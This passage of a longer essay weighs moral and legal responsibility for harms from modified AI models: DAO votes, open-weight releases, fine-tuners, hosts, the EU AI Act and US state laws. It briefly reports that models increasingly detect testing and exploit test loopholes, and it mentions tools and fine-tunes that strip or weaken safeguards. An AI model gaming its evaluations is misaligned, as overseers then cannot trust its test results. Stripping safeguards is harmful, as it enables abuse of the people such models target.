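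At least two people kept the money in every one of these charity groups, so each of them could correctly say that the donation would have been lost anyway. But that was true only because someone else had also been selfish. If five members of a group kept the money, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of them 1/5, since the other four would have had to change their choices before that person's choice made a difference. I don't think that makes any of them a fifth as selfish as someone who keeps the money alone, because each made the same choice for the same ten euros.

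A third version of the charity experiment is the closest to a DAO vote with a running count. In it, 240 people in 30 groups chose one after another and could see earlier members' choices. Once someone had canceled the donation, about 95% of those who followed kept the money. Only two of the 30 groups donated. The adviser's later voters may similarly conclude from a running count that opposition is pointless, though one selfish choice irreversibly decided the outcome in the experiment, which isn't true of most votes.

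The excuse has some force when refusing would harm the person who refuses and achieve nothing. An engineer who would lose her job for refusing to install the new instructions, and whose colleague would install them within the hour, is less to blame than the delegates who approved them. The excuse is much weaker for a delegate, who loses almost nothing by voting no. Falk and his coauthors quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who went to prison for his part in hiding the energy company's losses. He said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it".

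### How people judge voters

The people who investigate the stroke will bring their own intuitions, whatever the right theory is. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum asked 208 people in the United States to judge members of imaginary committees. The researchers varied the size of the committee (three or five), the number of votes needed to pass a policy, each member's party and how each one voted. Each participant saw 17 of the 170 resulting situations and rated how responsible a member was for the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

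Ratings went up as a vote came closer to being decisive, as Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts. But the formula explains only part of the pattern. People also gave higher ratings to members who voted differently from most of the committee. When a policy failed, they held a member more responsible for voting against it if that member's own party supported it. A statistical model with all these factors accounted for 62% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 33% for a model that left out how surprising the vote was.

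In later work on voting, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues test the idea that people consider both what a vote reveals about someone's character and how it affected the result. That might explain the interest in surprising votes, since we learn more about a person from them than from predictable ones. But this interest could also mislead an investigator. Nobody is surprised when a delegate who approves everything approves dangerous instructions, yet that delegate is hardly less to blame than a careful one who slips once.

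The experiment is a limited guide to blame. The policies had numbers but no content, so participants couldn't know whether passing one was good or bad. The researchers asked only about members whose votes matched the outcome, and no committee member abstained, so the results don't show how people judge members who are outvoted or abstain.

### Abstainers, dissenters, delegators and late buyers

People who don't vote can still be responsible for the result. Suppose a proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against. If the delegate with 21 votes stays away, the delegate with 42 can outvote those with 15, 12 and 10. If the absent delegate had voted no, the instructions would have lost by 58 to 42, so her absence has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the largest delegate's yes vote.

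Whether she is to blame depends on why she was absent and what she had agreed to do. Unlike someone with three tokens and a full-time job, a delegate has accepted other people's votes and with them some duty to use them. Her absence may also be unfair to the delegates who do the work. Nefsky discusses a case from Jonathan Glover in which six people could push a car uphill but eight are available. If two sit and watch, the others have to push harder. Glover thought this was no argument for voting, because nobody has to do more when someone else stays at home. It is a better argument for reading proposals, since every delegate who skips the reading leaves more of it to the rest.

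Outvoted dissenters normally have a degree of 0, but a quorum can create an exception. Suppose the quorum is 50 votes, and votes against count toward it. The largest delegate casts 42 votes for the instructions, a delegate with 10 votes casts them against, and the others stay away. The total is 52, so the vote is valid and the instructions pass. If the dissenter had stayed away too, the vote would have failed for lack of a quorum, so the dissenter's votes were decisive in passing the instructions. Blaming the dissenter would be absurd unless they foresaw this, because being a cause, even a decisive one, is very different from being at fault.

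A token holder who voted no but stays in the DAO may still owe something. On Kutz's view, she is a bit like the friend who fetched the drinks. She isn't at fault for the instructions, but it would be reasonable to expect her to support compensation for the man and to give up any profit she made from the instructions. If she knew of evidence that they were dangerous and didn't share it, she is to blame for that, whichever way she voted.

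For holders who delegate, the formula gives a degree of responsibility that few people would accept. Suppose 42 people with one token each chose the largest delegate, and the proposal passed with 73 votes. If the delegate with 21 votes had voted no and one other holder had withdrawn a token, the proposal would have had 51 votes, and any further withdrawal would have defeated it. Those two changes make a single holder decisive, so each of the 42 has a degree of 1/3, not far below the 1/2 of the delegate who cast 10 votes in person. Halpern's weighted version gives each holder 1/23, which seems more sensible.

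What the holder knew about the delegate matters more. Choosing someone with a good record and leaving the decision to them is a reasonable way to take part. But if the delegate had announced that they would vote for the instructions, the holder had read the test results, and the rules let her take her vote back in time, she had much the same choice as someone voting in person. A holder who supplied most of a delegate's votes, or told the delegate how to use them, should count as a voter.

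Someone who bought tokens after the stroke can't have helped cause it, so they aren't to blame for it. They may still lose money if the DAO pays compensation from its treasury. Their tokens also give them a vote, and if they learn about the stroke and vote to keep the instructions, they share the blame for the next person the adviser hurts. A delegate who voted yes and sold every token the following day has lost the power to put things right, but is still just as much to blame for the man's stroke.

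## Judge how far those who release open weights answer for later changes

In the fine-tune version of the stroke case, the company that trained the base model did nothing after publishing its weights. It didn't choose the posts about herbal remedies, and it may never have heard of the hobbyist. But the hobbyist could not have made the fine-tune without the company's weights.

Specialists have not settled whether a company that releases open weights shares the blame when someone modifies its model for harmful purposes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats responsibility in such cases as an "open question". Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, published the framework in November 2026 as detailed guidance for developers.

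Moral argument can make a little more progress, as long as we ask separately whether the company was wrong to release the model as it did and whether it is to blame for what a particular stranger later did with it.

### The case for blaming the releaser

Developers can hardly claim to be surprised by misuse. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American radio network NPR, says that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that people had stripped of their safeguards by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A would-be abuser doesn't need much skill either, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, anyone can download a stripped model once a capable team has made and published it.

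The number of stripped models is a poor measure of how much harm they do. People run them on their own machines, where nobody can monitor their use, so the evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. WYSU mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. Stripped models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular program for removing safeguards, told NPR that AI models are tools, and he objects to a few large companies deciding what the models are allowed to output.

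Foreseeing misuse isn't enough to make a developer blameworthy. A carmaker knows that drunk drivers will kill people with its cars, but we don't usually blame it for those deaths unless it left out a cheap part that would have saved some of the victims. So anyone who blames the developer needs to name a precaution it should have taken.

One option is a slower release. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back, so it should consider the risks beforehand. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer that publishes everything on the first day loses the chance to learn from these earlier stages. Carelessness is harder to excuse when a release can't be undone, though not every irreversible release is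 wrong, since a published chemistry textbook can't be recalled either.

Another precaution is testing before release, when only the developer has the model and outsiders can test it only by invitation. Tse and colleagues want developers to test the version they plan to publish and also to tamper with it themselves, to find out the worst that a skilled team could turn it into. A developer that skipped this step can't defend itself by saying it didn't know what the model could become.

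A developer that did test may still have missed a problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers also cannot test every possible variant. The hobbyist was the first person who could have tested a model trained on those particular posts. It is therefore fairer to blame developers for not testing than for missing a problem despite testing.

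A third precaution is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can restore an ability the model never learned. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defenses. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole technical fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but not for simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. A developer could reasonably be expected to filter out the dangerous technical material, but filtering would not have kept the health chatbot from recommending herbs.

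Developers also gain reputation and customers when people adopt their models. As with token holders, this is a better reason to ask them for compensation than to blame them. A university that published an untested model would be just as careless as a company that did so, even if the university earned nothing from it.

### The case against

Someone who fine-tunes a model to make sexual pictures of a classmate has made a free choice, which is certainly a good reason to put most of the blame on them. Whoever supplied the tool can still be to blame, although many people think that the user's free choice breaks the moral link between the supplier and the harm. One person can be fully to blame without clearing everyone else. If a shopkeeper sells petrol to a man who has just announced that he will burn down his neighbor's house, the arsonist is fully to blame and the shopkeeper is to blame too.

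A developer usually knows much less than this shopkeeper. It knows that some people who download its model will abuse it, but not which ones, and it can't turn them away without turning everyone away. That supports blaming it less than the shopkeeper. The argument applies only if the later person knew what they were choosing, so it doesn't help the developer if a fine-tuner did the damage by accident.

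A second defense is that the release added little to the danger. Tse and colleagues say the added risk is minimal if people can already do the same harm with cheap and accessible tools. This defense is a claim about how much worse the release made things, unlike the excuse that someone else would have done it, and researchers can test it. They can adapt a model for misuse as an attacker would and compare the result with what was already available. But most evaluations don't make such comparisons systematically, so a developer that relies on this defense should have to show its results.

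Developers can also abuse this defense when they release models in quick succession. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but Tse and colleagues warn that such small increases can add up to a large one. A developer that publishes a slightly stronger model every spring therefore can't fairly use its own previous model as the baseline each time. Competitors' models aren't a much better baseline. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If companies may justify their releases by citing each other's models, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

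The releaser's best argument is the benefits of openness. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced ones.

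These benefits can justify a release even if the developer knows that some people will misuse it. They don't excuse a careless release, since the hospital would get the same privacy from a properly tested model. Some benefits don't require publishing the weights. The hospital needs a copy, but researchers can often do their checks under supervised access. The people harmed also tend not to be the people who benefit, so a victim can still reasonably ask the developer for help. A developer that cites successful fine-tunes as a reason for openness can't disregard the harmful ones.

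Developers also point out that they no longer control the model, but they may still be to blame for giving up control. A driver who jumps out of a moving car can't control where it goes next, but he may still be to blame for a crash, depending on why he jumped.

A developer usually keeps some influence after releasing a model's weights. It can publish a warning, ask hosts to remove a dangerous variant, or release a corrected version. Fine-tuners don't have to adopt the correction, and many won't, but that is no reason to withhold it.

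On balance, the developer answers for its decision to release the weights and for the precautions it took. Its share of the blame for a later harm depends on whether a reasonable precaution would have made that kind of harm less likely. It is rarely to blame for the details of what a stranger does with the weights.

### Responsibility without fault

Harm sometimes happens even when everyone is careful, and on the view so far, nobody is then to blame. Suppose the developer tested its model and published warnings, the hobbyist chose sensible data, and the person who merged the two models checked both beforehand, but the merged model still gives a dangerous answer that neither original model would have given.

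Luciano Floridi argues in *Faultless responsibility* (2016) that when morally neutral acts combine to cause a harm, we should hold everyone who contributed responsible. Intentions don't combine the way causes do. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and their acts together cause a harm, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause it. If we judge people only by their intentions, we will therefore find nobody responsible.

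Floridi suggests starting with whoever was affected. If they are worse off, we look for everyone in the network who helped cause that, and each of them is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though there can be reasons to override this default.

Floridi adapts three ideas from other fields. Back propagation trains a neural network by passing the error in its output backward and adjusting each connection that contributed to it. Floridi would similarly pass responsibility back from a harm to the people who contributed to it. Strict liability is the legal idea that someone may have to pay for harm even if they weren't at fault. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. If all the contributors knew about a rule like Floridi's in advance, each would have a reason to check on the others. For example, someone merging two models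 might ask how their makers had tested them.

The obvious objection is that this separates responsibility from blame. Floridi's default requires only a causal connection, while List and Thompson also require knowledge and free choice, as do most accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under Floridi's default, the woman who wrote that ginger tea had settled her stomach would be fully responsible for the stroke, and so would a hobbyist who saw the bad test replies and published the model anyway. If "responsible" applies equally to both, we can no longer use it to identify who did wrong.

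Floridi could accept this, because he wants to focus on preventing harm rather than on rewarding and punishing individuals. But it would be clearer to say that contributors have a duty to help repair the damage and prevent more of it, and to keep "blame" for people who were at fault. Even as a rule about repair, his default is too demanding for the woman on the forum, who can do nothing about the model now.

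It works better for people who still have some influence, like the developer and the host. They would have to explain why they shouldn't help, whereas now the victim usually has to show why they should. A developer that did nothing wrong could then still owe it to the man's family to answer their questions promptly and warn other users.

### What contributors say about their own responsibility

Interviews show that each of the people who build these systems can sincerely believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, an early example, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people involved in an open-source project for swapping faces in videos. The project's leaders opposed using it to make pornography without consent. They had chosen its open-source licence themselves, but said that the licence left them unable to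 prevent this use.

Others said that deepfakes were coming with or without them, or that the software was just a tool. One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which nobody blames for an offensive painting. The leaders had considered adding a pornography filter but decided against it, because anyone could remove the filter and users might move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules.

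They could still refuse to help. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornographic deepfakes, and they publicly stated which uses they opposed. But this refusal had limits, because crash reports sometimes revealed that a user was making pornography. One leader said he needed the reports to improve the software but tried not to read that part, so by Thompson's standard he can't plead ignorance of how the software was used.

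Professional engineers gave similar answers. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but typically thought that dealing with it was a job for someone earlier or later in the supply chain. One who worked on general-purpose methods compared himself to someone who builds pipe-making machines. He said that if a customer turned a pipe into a gun barrel, "I didn't make the gun," and he didn't know how he could stop it.

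An engineer who built translation demos from existing parts said he was not fully responsible for the framework he had used, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. At a company that made virtual-reality products for the defense industry, a technical lead was glad that program managers dealt with the customers. Widder and Nafus blame much of this on modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also leads engineers to treat whatever happens outside their own part as someone else's concern.

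Both studies predate the boom in fine-tuned models. Kang and colleagues more recently interviewed 19 hobbyists, who accepted more responsibility, at least in conversation. All of them said that some models, such as those that depict children sexually or identifiable people realistically, can lead to further harm once public. Twelve thought that platforms must ban models capable of serious harm and that creators share responsibility for keeping the platforms safe. One tested other people's models before building on them.

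Seven creators had reservations about strict rules. Several thought creators should be responsible up to release, by using safe data and writing clear documentation, and users should answer for what they do afterward. One had seen his model used to make pornographic images without his agreement. In some of their private groups, the rules mainly protected members from having their work copied without credit, and were less strict about harmful models unless a member was the victim.

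We shouldn't read too much into the difference between the hobbyists and the earlier interviewees, since the three studies covered different kinds of people. Kang and colleagues also noticed in their pilot interviews that people tended to give answers that made them look good, and changed their questions to reduce this. The same practical problem appears in all three studies. The upstream engineer leaves safety to whoever deploys the system, who may assume that the supplier has already checked it. Each can sincerely think the other is better placed to check, and then nobody does. General appeals to be responsible won't fix this, because each participant needs to know which checks are theirs.

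### What licences and hosts can do

A developer that worries about misuse can forbid it in the licence, but many open-source developers dislike the idea. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) explains that the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, opposes even a ban on using software for torture. The foundation argues that such a ban would be unenforceable, and that if every developer added their own bans, such as on war or meat production, users would find it practically impossible to obey them all.

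Experience with open-weight models supports the point about enforcement. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. Many later users never see the restriction because it was not passed on with the model.

Companies with lawyers will still usually comply with a ban. A fine-tuner who has read it can't claim to have thought the developer didn't mind, and a host can cite it when removing a variant. But it does almost nothing to stop someone who is already willing to break the law. If a developer has good reason to fear such a person, the ban doesn't count as a precaution against them, and it shouldn't reduce the developer's share of the blame if that person does what the developer feared.

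Hosts have more practical power, because most people get their models from a few large sites. Tse and colleagues count these sites among the main points of control left once the weights are public. Hosts can refuse uploads, limit who may download a model, or attach a warning.

Deciding what to remove is harder. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), GitHub quickly took down DeepNude in 2019, which made fake nude pictures and worked only on images of women, but treated a general face-swapping project differently. That distinction seems reasonable, since a program whose only use is abusive has no legitimate users to protect. A host can also restrict a project without removing it. GitHub put the project that Widder and colleagues studied behind a login page, and the project's leader adopted a code of conduct to get the restriction lifted.

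Removing a model from a site won't reach existing copies, and determined people will find another source. Weidmann is already working to keep his program available in case the large sites take down stripped models. But one person Widder and colleagues interviewed thought even a removable restriction would stop many users, because they only want the end result and don't care how the software works. If so, a host can prevent some harm by making abusive models harder to find, and a host that could easily do this but doesn't is partly to blame for that harm.

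### Three kinds of variant

Each party's responsibility depends heavily on what the modifier intended and could have known. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Although the proposal concerns regulation, the same four factors help with the moral question. The table applies them to a harmless medical fine-tune, a variant made for abuse, and a well-meant fine-tune that accidentally weakened the model's safeguards.

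| Variant | Releaser owes | Modifier owes | Host owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless medical fine-tune | An honest account of the model's known weaknesses | Tests on the questions that patients will ask, and a clear statement of limits | A page that keeps the original warnings visible |
| Variant made for abuse | Reasonable precautions before release, and help in finding and reporting variants | Not to make it; failing that, to withdraw it and help the victims | Prompt removal, and a block on repeat uploads |
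| Accidental weakening of safeguards | A warning that this can happen, and a test that others can run | To run the test before publishing, and to correct or withdraw the model if it fails | To pass on the warning and show whether anyone has run the test |

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model to explain discharge letters in plain language, and the model works well. Nobody is to blame, because there was no harm, but the clinic and the model's developer still had duties, because nobody could know in advance that it would work. The clinic has the most to do, since it knows its patients and chooses the data. The developer can't be expected to know about discharge letters, but it should say if its own tests showed that the model invents drug doses.

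Someone who modifies a model for abuse has chosen the harm and deserves most of the blame. The developer's share depends on what it did before release. If it trained an image model without removing sexual images of children from the data, it is seriously at fault. If it filtered the data, tested what people could modify the model to do, and released it in stages, but someone still made an abusive variant, it may not be to blame at all. The host's duty to act becomes urgent once it receives a complaint, because every day of delay allows more downloads.

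The least intuitive case is accidental damage to a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken them, which researchers had demonstrated by 2023. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss this. Suppose a teacher fine-tunes a model on several thousand friendly answers to homework questions and publishes it for other schools. The model is now slightly more likely to answer a distressed pupil's question about self-harm instead of refusing and suggesting help. The teacher didn't want this and had no obvious reason to expect it.

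Here the developer could well bear more of the blame than the teacher. It knew or should have known about the danger, and it could have warned thousands of fine-tuners in a single paragraph. It can't defend itself by pointing to the teacher's free choice, because the teacher never chose to weaken anything. But if the developer had published a clear warning and an easy test, and the teacher had ignored them, most of the blame would move to the teacher.

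The stroke case is like the accidental one in that the hobbyist didn't mean to hurt anybody. But the hobbyist chose the subject of the data, and anyone could have foreseen the danger it created. If the hobbyist also saw bad test replies, the developer's share of the blame for the stroke is small at most. A developer that released its model without any serious testing still did wrong, and would have even if the man had never had a stroke.

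## Apply the legal rules on modified models

The hobbyist who published the health model probably deserves most of the blame for the stroke, but the law may not apply to the hobbyist. In the European Union, the AI Act determines who must document and test a model, and the new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people injured by a defective product. In the United States, a few states regulate the largest developers, and injured people rely mostly on older laws.

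### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most duties under the AI Act fall on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. This section covers the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations by a computer) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

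The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the altered version. The Commission thinks this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has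 had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

The hobbyist is nowhere near that threshold. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft, gives a rough formula for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose the base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. If the hobbyist trained it three times over on 5,000 forum posts of 200 tokens each, the fine-tune took about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The hobbyist would have needed more than a million times as much compute to reach the threshold. Merging or compressing models usually involves little or no training, so the other two people in the chain are even further below it.

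They may also fall outside the rule because they aren't placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the download is free. Someone who shares a model for fun probably isn't doing that. The site that hosts the model usually isn't the provider either. In the Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider.

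The test is easy to apply if the compute figures are available, but compute is a poor measure of danger. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) warns that a compute threshold may miss changes that use little compute but greatly alter a model's risks. It cites the researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would count altering a model's parameters to jailbreak it as a substantial modification. The Commission could reach the same result under its broader test, since the one-third figure is only an indication. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies as passing the threshold. People who strip out safeguards therefore have little reason to expect the Commission to pursue them under this rule.

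### Five changes of 10 percent

Suppose a company publishes a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Amir fine-tunes it with a tenth as much compute and publishes the result. Beth does the same to Amir's version, Carlos to Beth's, Dana to Carlos's and Emil to Dana's. Each adds 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and none of them knows the others.

| Person | Compute behind the model received (× 10²⁴) | Compute after the change (× 10²⁴) | Own addition, compared with the model received | Everyone's additions so far, compared with the company's model |
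|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 8.0 | 8.8 | 10% | 10% |
| Beth | 8.8 | 9.6 | 9.1% | 20% |
| Carlos | 9.6 | 10.4 | 8.3% | 30% |
| Dana | 10.4 | 11.2 | 7.7% | 40% |
| Emil | 11.2 | 12.0 | 7.1% | 50% |

Dana's change takes the total past a third of the compute used to train the original model. But the European Commission compares each modification with the original model separately, and has no rule for adding up different people's changes. None of the five becomes a provider on the compute test, even though Emil's version has had 50% more training compute than the company's.

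The answer would be less certain if Amir had made all five changes himself. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission didn't settle whether one modifier's successive changes add up, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. If the five had planned the work together, the Commission might treat them as a collaborative, whose coordinator is usually the provider of a model developed for it. Their combined change of 50% would then be well over the one-third threshold. So five strangers may escape duties that five collaborators would have for the same training.

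Compute does accumulate toward the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. When someone builds on existing weights, the compute that went into those weights counts too. Carlos's version passes that threshold, yet under the one-third test Carlos isn't its provider and has none of the extra duties. The AI Office had proposed that a modifier would become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original's compute plus their own exceeded 10²⁵ and they knew, or should have known, the original figure. That rule could have applied to Carlos if Beth's version counted as his original. The final guidelines' section on modifiers has no such rule.

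The result can also change if the company keeps its compute figures secret. When a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, and the model doesn't pose systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10²³. Amir's addition is 24 times that threshold, so he would meet the test for becoming a provider.

### Below the threshold

If no modifier counts as a provider, it isn't clear who must keep the altered model's documentation up to date. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the duty stays with the original provider. An exception may apply if the modifier markets the model under their own name or trademark. Modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider what they changed, so Orrick recommends contracts that require them to report changes, allow audits and cover any resulting fines.

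That is reasonable advice for a company with a few dozen business customers. An open-weight developer can't negotiate with thousands of strangers, and it could lose the Act's open-source exemption by adding such terms to the licence. The think tank CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues more broadly that the Act assumes a mostly linear chain from model to system to user, whereas developers now build on each other's models in much more tangled ways.

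Under the open-source exemption, a provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and basic information about the model's design and use, and let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model without paying. Licences that limit use to research or require extra permission above a certain number of users don't qualify, but the European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

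Models with systemic risk never qualify for the exemption. For smaller models, the documents it waives include the results of the developer's own tests, which would help investigators show what the developer knew before releasing the weights.

### Systems, and what changed in 2026

The Act has a separate rule for AI systems, which combine a model with the software that people use. Someone becomes the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it, putting their own name on it, or giving an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. This rule depends on purpose and safety, so a clinic that rewrote the instructions of another company's high-risk system could become its provider without training anything. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that such a change may also affect the system's original provider.

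The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists new bans and more enforcement powers for the AI Office among the main changes, but no new test for people who modify models. The existing test comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act.

One ban matters a great deal for image models. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market or use an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Under the provisional deal, the ban also covers systems marketed without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law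 Society of Ireland, 2026, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*). App makers therefore can't defend themselves just by saying they intended something else.

But the ban applies to systems, and according to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An app that undresses people in photographs is clearly a system. A fine-tuner who uploads only a deepfake model, as people do on Civitai, could argue that a file of weights is not a system. Other laws, including criminal law, may still apply to the fine-tuner.

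### Who has to pay for an injury

The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law, so a person who isn't bound by the AI Act's duties may still owe compensation. National laws must apply the new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

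The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death and injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository does not by itself count as commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's free software into a product it sells, an injured customer can claim against the company for a defect in that software, but not against the volunteer.

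Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk. This definition doesn't depend on compute, so the hobbyist's fine-tune could qualify even though it used about a five-millionth of the compute behind the original.

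The hobbyist is probably not liable under the directive, because they gave the model away. If they had sold it, they could be liable even if they had never seen the bad test replies. The same is true of the person who merged the model and the person who repackaged it.

A company that releases weights for free to attract customers for its other services may well be acting commercially, but courts will have to decide that. Even if it is, it has a defense if the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. This defense would work if the herbal remedies came from the hobbyist's data, but not if the base model already told people to stop taking blood thinners.

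The health adviser run by a DAO is a clearer case, because the man paid a subscription. Whoever legally supplied the adviser would be its manufacturer, and couldn't avoid liability by blaming a free model inside it.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

People can still sue for negligence under national law, but they normally have to prove fault as well as causation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

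Its loss matters most for harms that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination, reputational damage and purely financial loss. A woman who loses a job offer because of a deepfake has to rely on national law, unless she also suffers a harm the directive covers. The proposal would have helped the family in the stroke case only modestly, because it created no liability for people who weren't at fault and its evidence rules were weaker for systems outside the high-risk category.

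### Fine-tunes under American state laws

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have dealt with fine-tunes most directly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new one. A smaller fine-tune would have counted as a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

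If Amir and the others had each added 10²⁵ operations to a model of that size, all five versions would have been derivatives, and the original developer's duty of care would have covered them. SB 1047 didn't add up different people's changes either, but someone still had a duty when each change was below the threshold. That duty would not have helped the man who had the stroke, because it covered only critical harm, which meant disasters such as mass casualties.

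California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes no comparable duty for fine-tunes made by outsiders. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's own later fine-tuning. However, people count as frontier developers only if they themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute, so someone who makes a small change to another company's frontier model has no duties under the law. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model.

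New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered models that cost more than $5 million to distill from a frontier model (that is, to train on its outputs), but later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's SB 53. Neither state's law gives an injured user a right to sue.

### The suit against xAI and Stability AI

A lawsuit in California will test how far older American laws reach. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, now called SpaceXAI, over sexual images that someone made from real photographs of them. They claim the images came from a third-party app licensed to use xAI's model Grok, Quartz reported. In July, two more plaintiffs joined, and the amended complaint added Stability AI, the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion, as a defendant, according to Michigan Public (2026).

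The claims against xAI concern a service it ran and licensed to others, not open weights. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the plaintiffs' law firms, alleges that xAI knowingly profited from a generator that could make explicit images of real people, including children, and refused to adopt the industry's standard protections. The amended complaint also alleges that xAI left the abusive images and the user's location data out of a mandatory report, then ignored investigators' requests for weeks.

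Open weights are central to the claims against Stability AI. Lieff Cabraser alleges that the company trained early versions on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards. When a later version with stronger restrictions was less popular, the company allegedly removed those restrictions from the next release. Other people then built "nudify" apps on its models. These claims are largely about precautions the company could have taken before release, and the moral case against a releaser is also strongest when it rests on such precautions.

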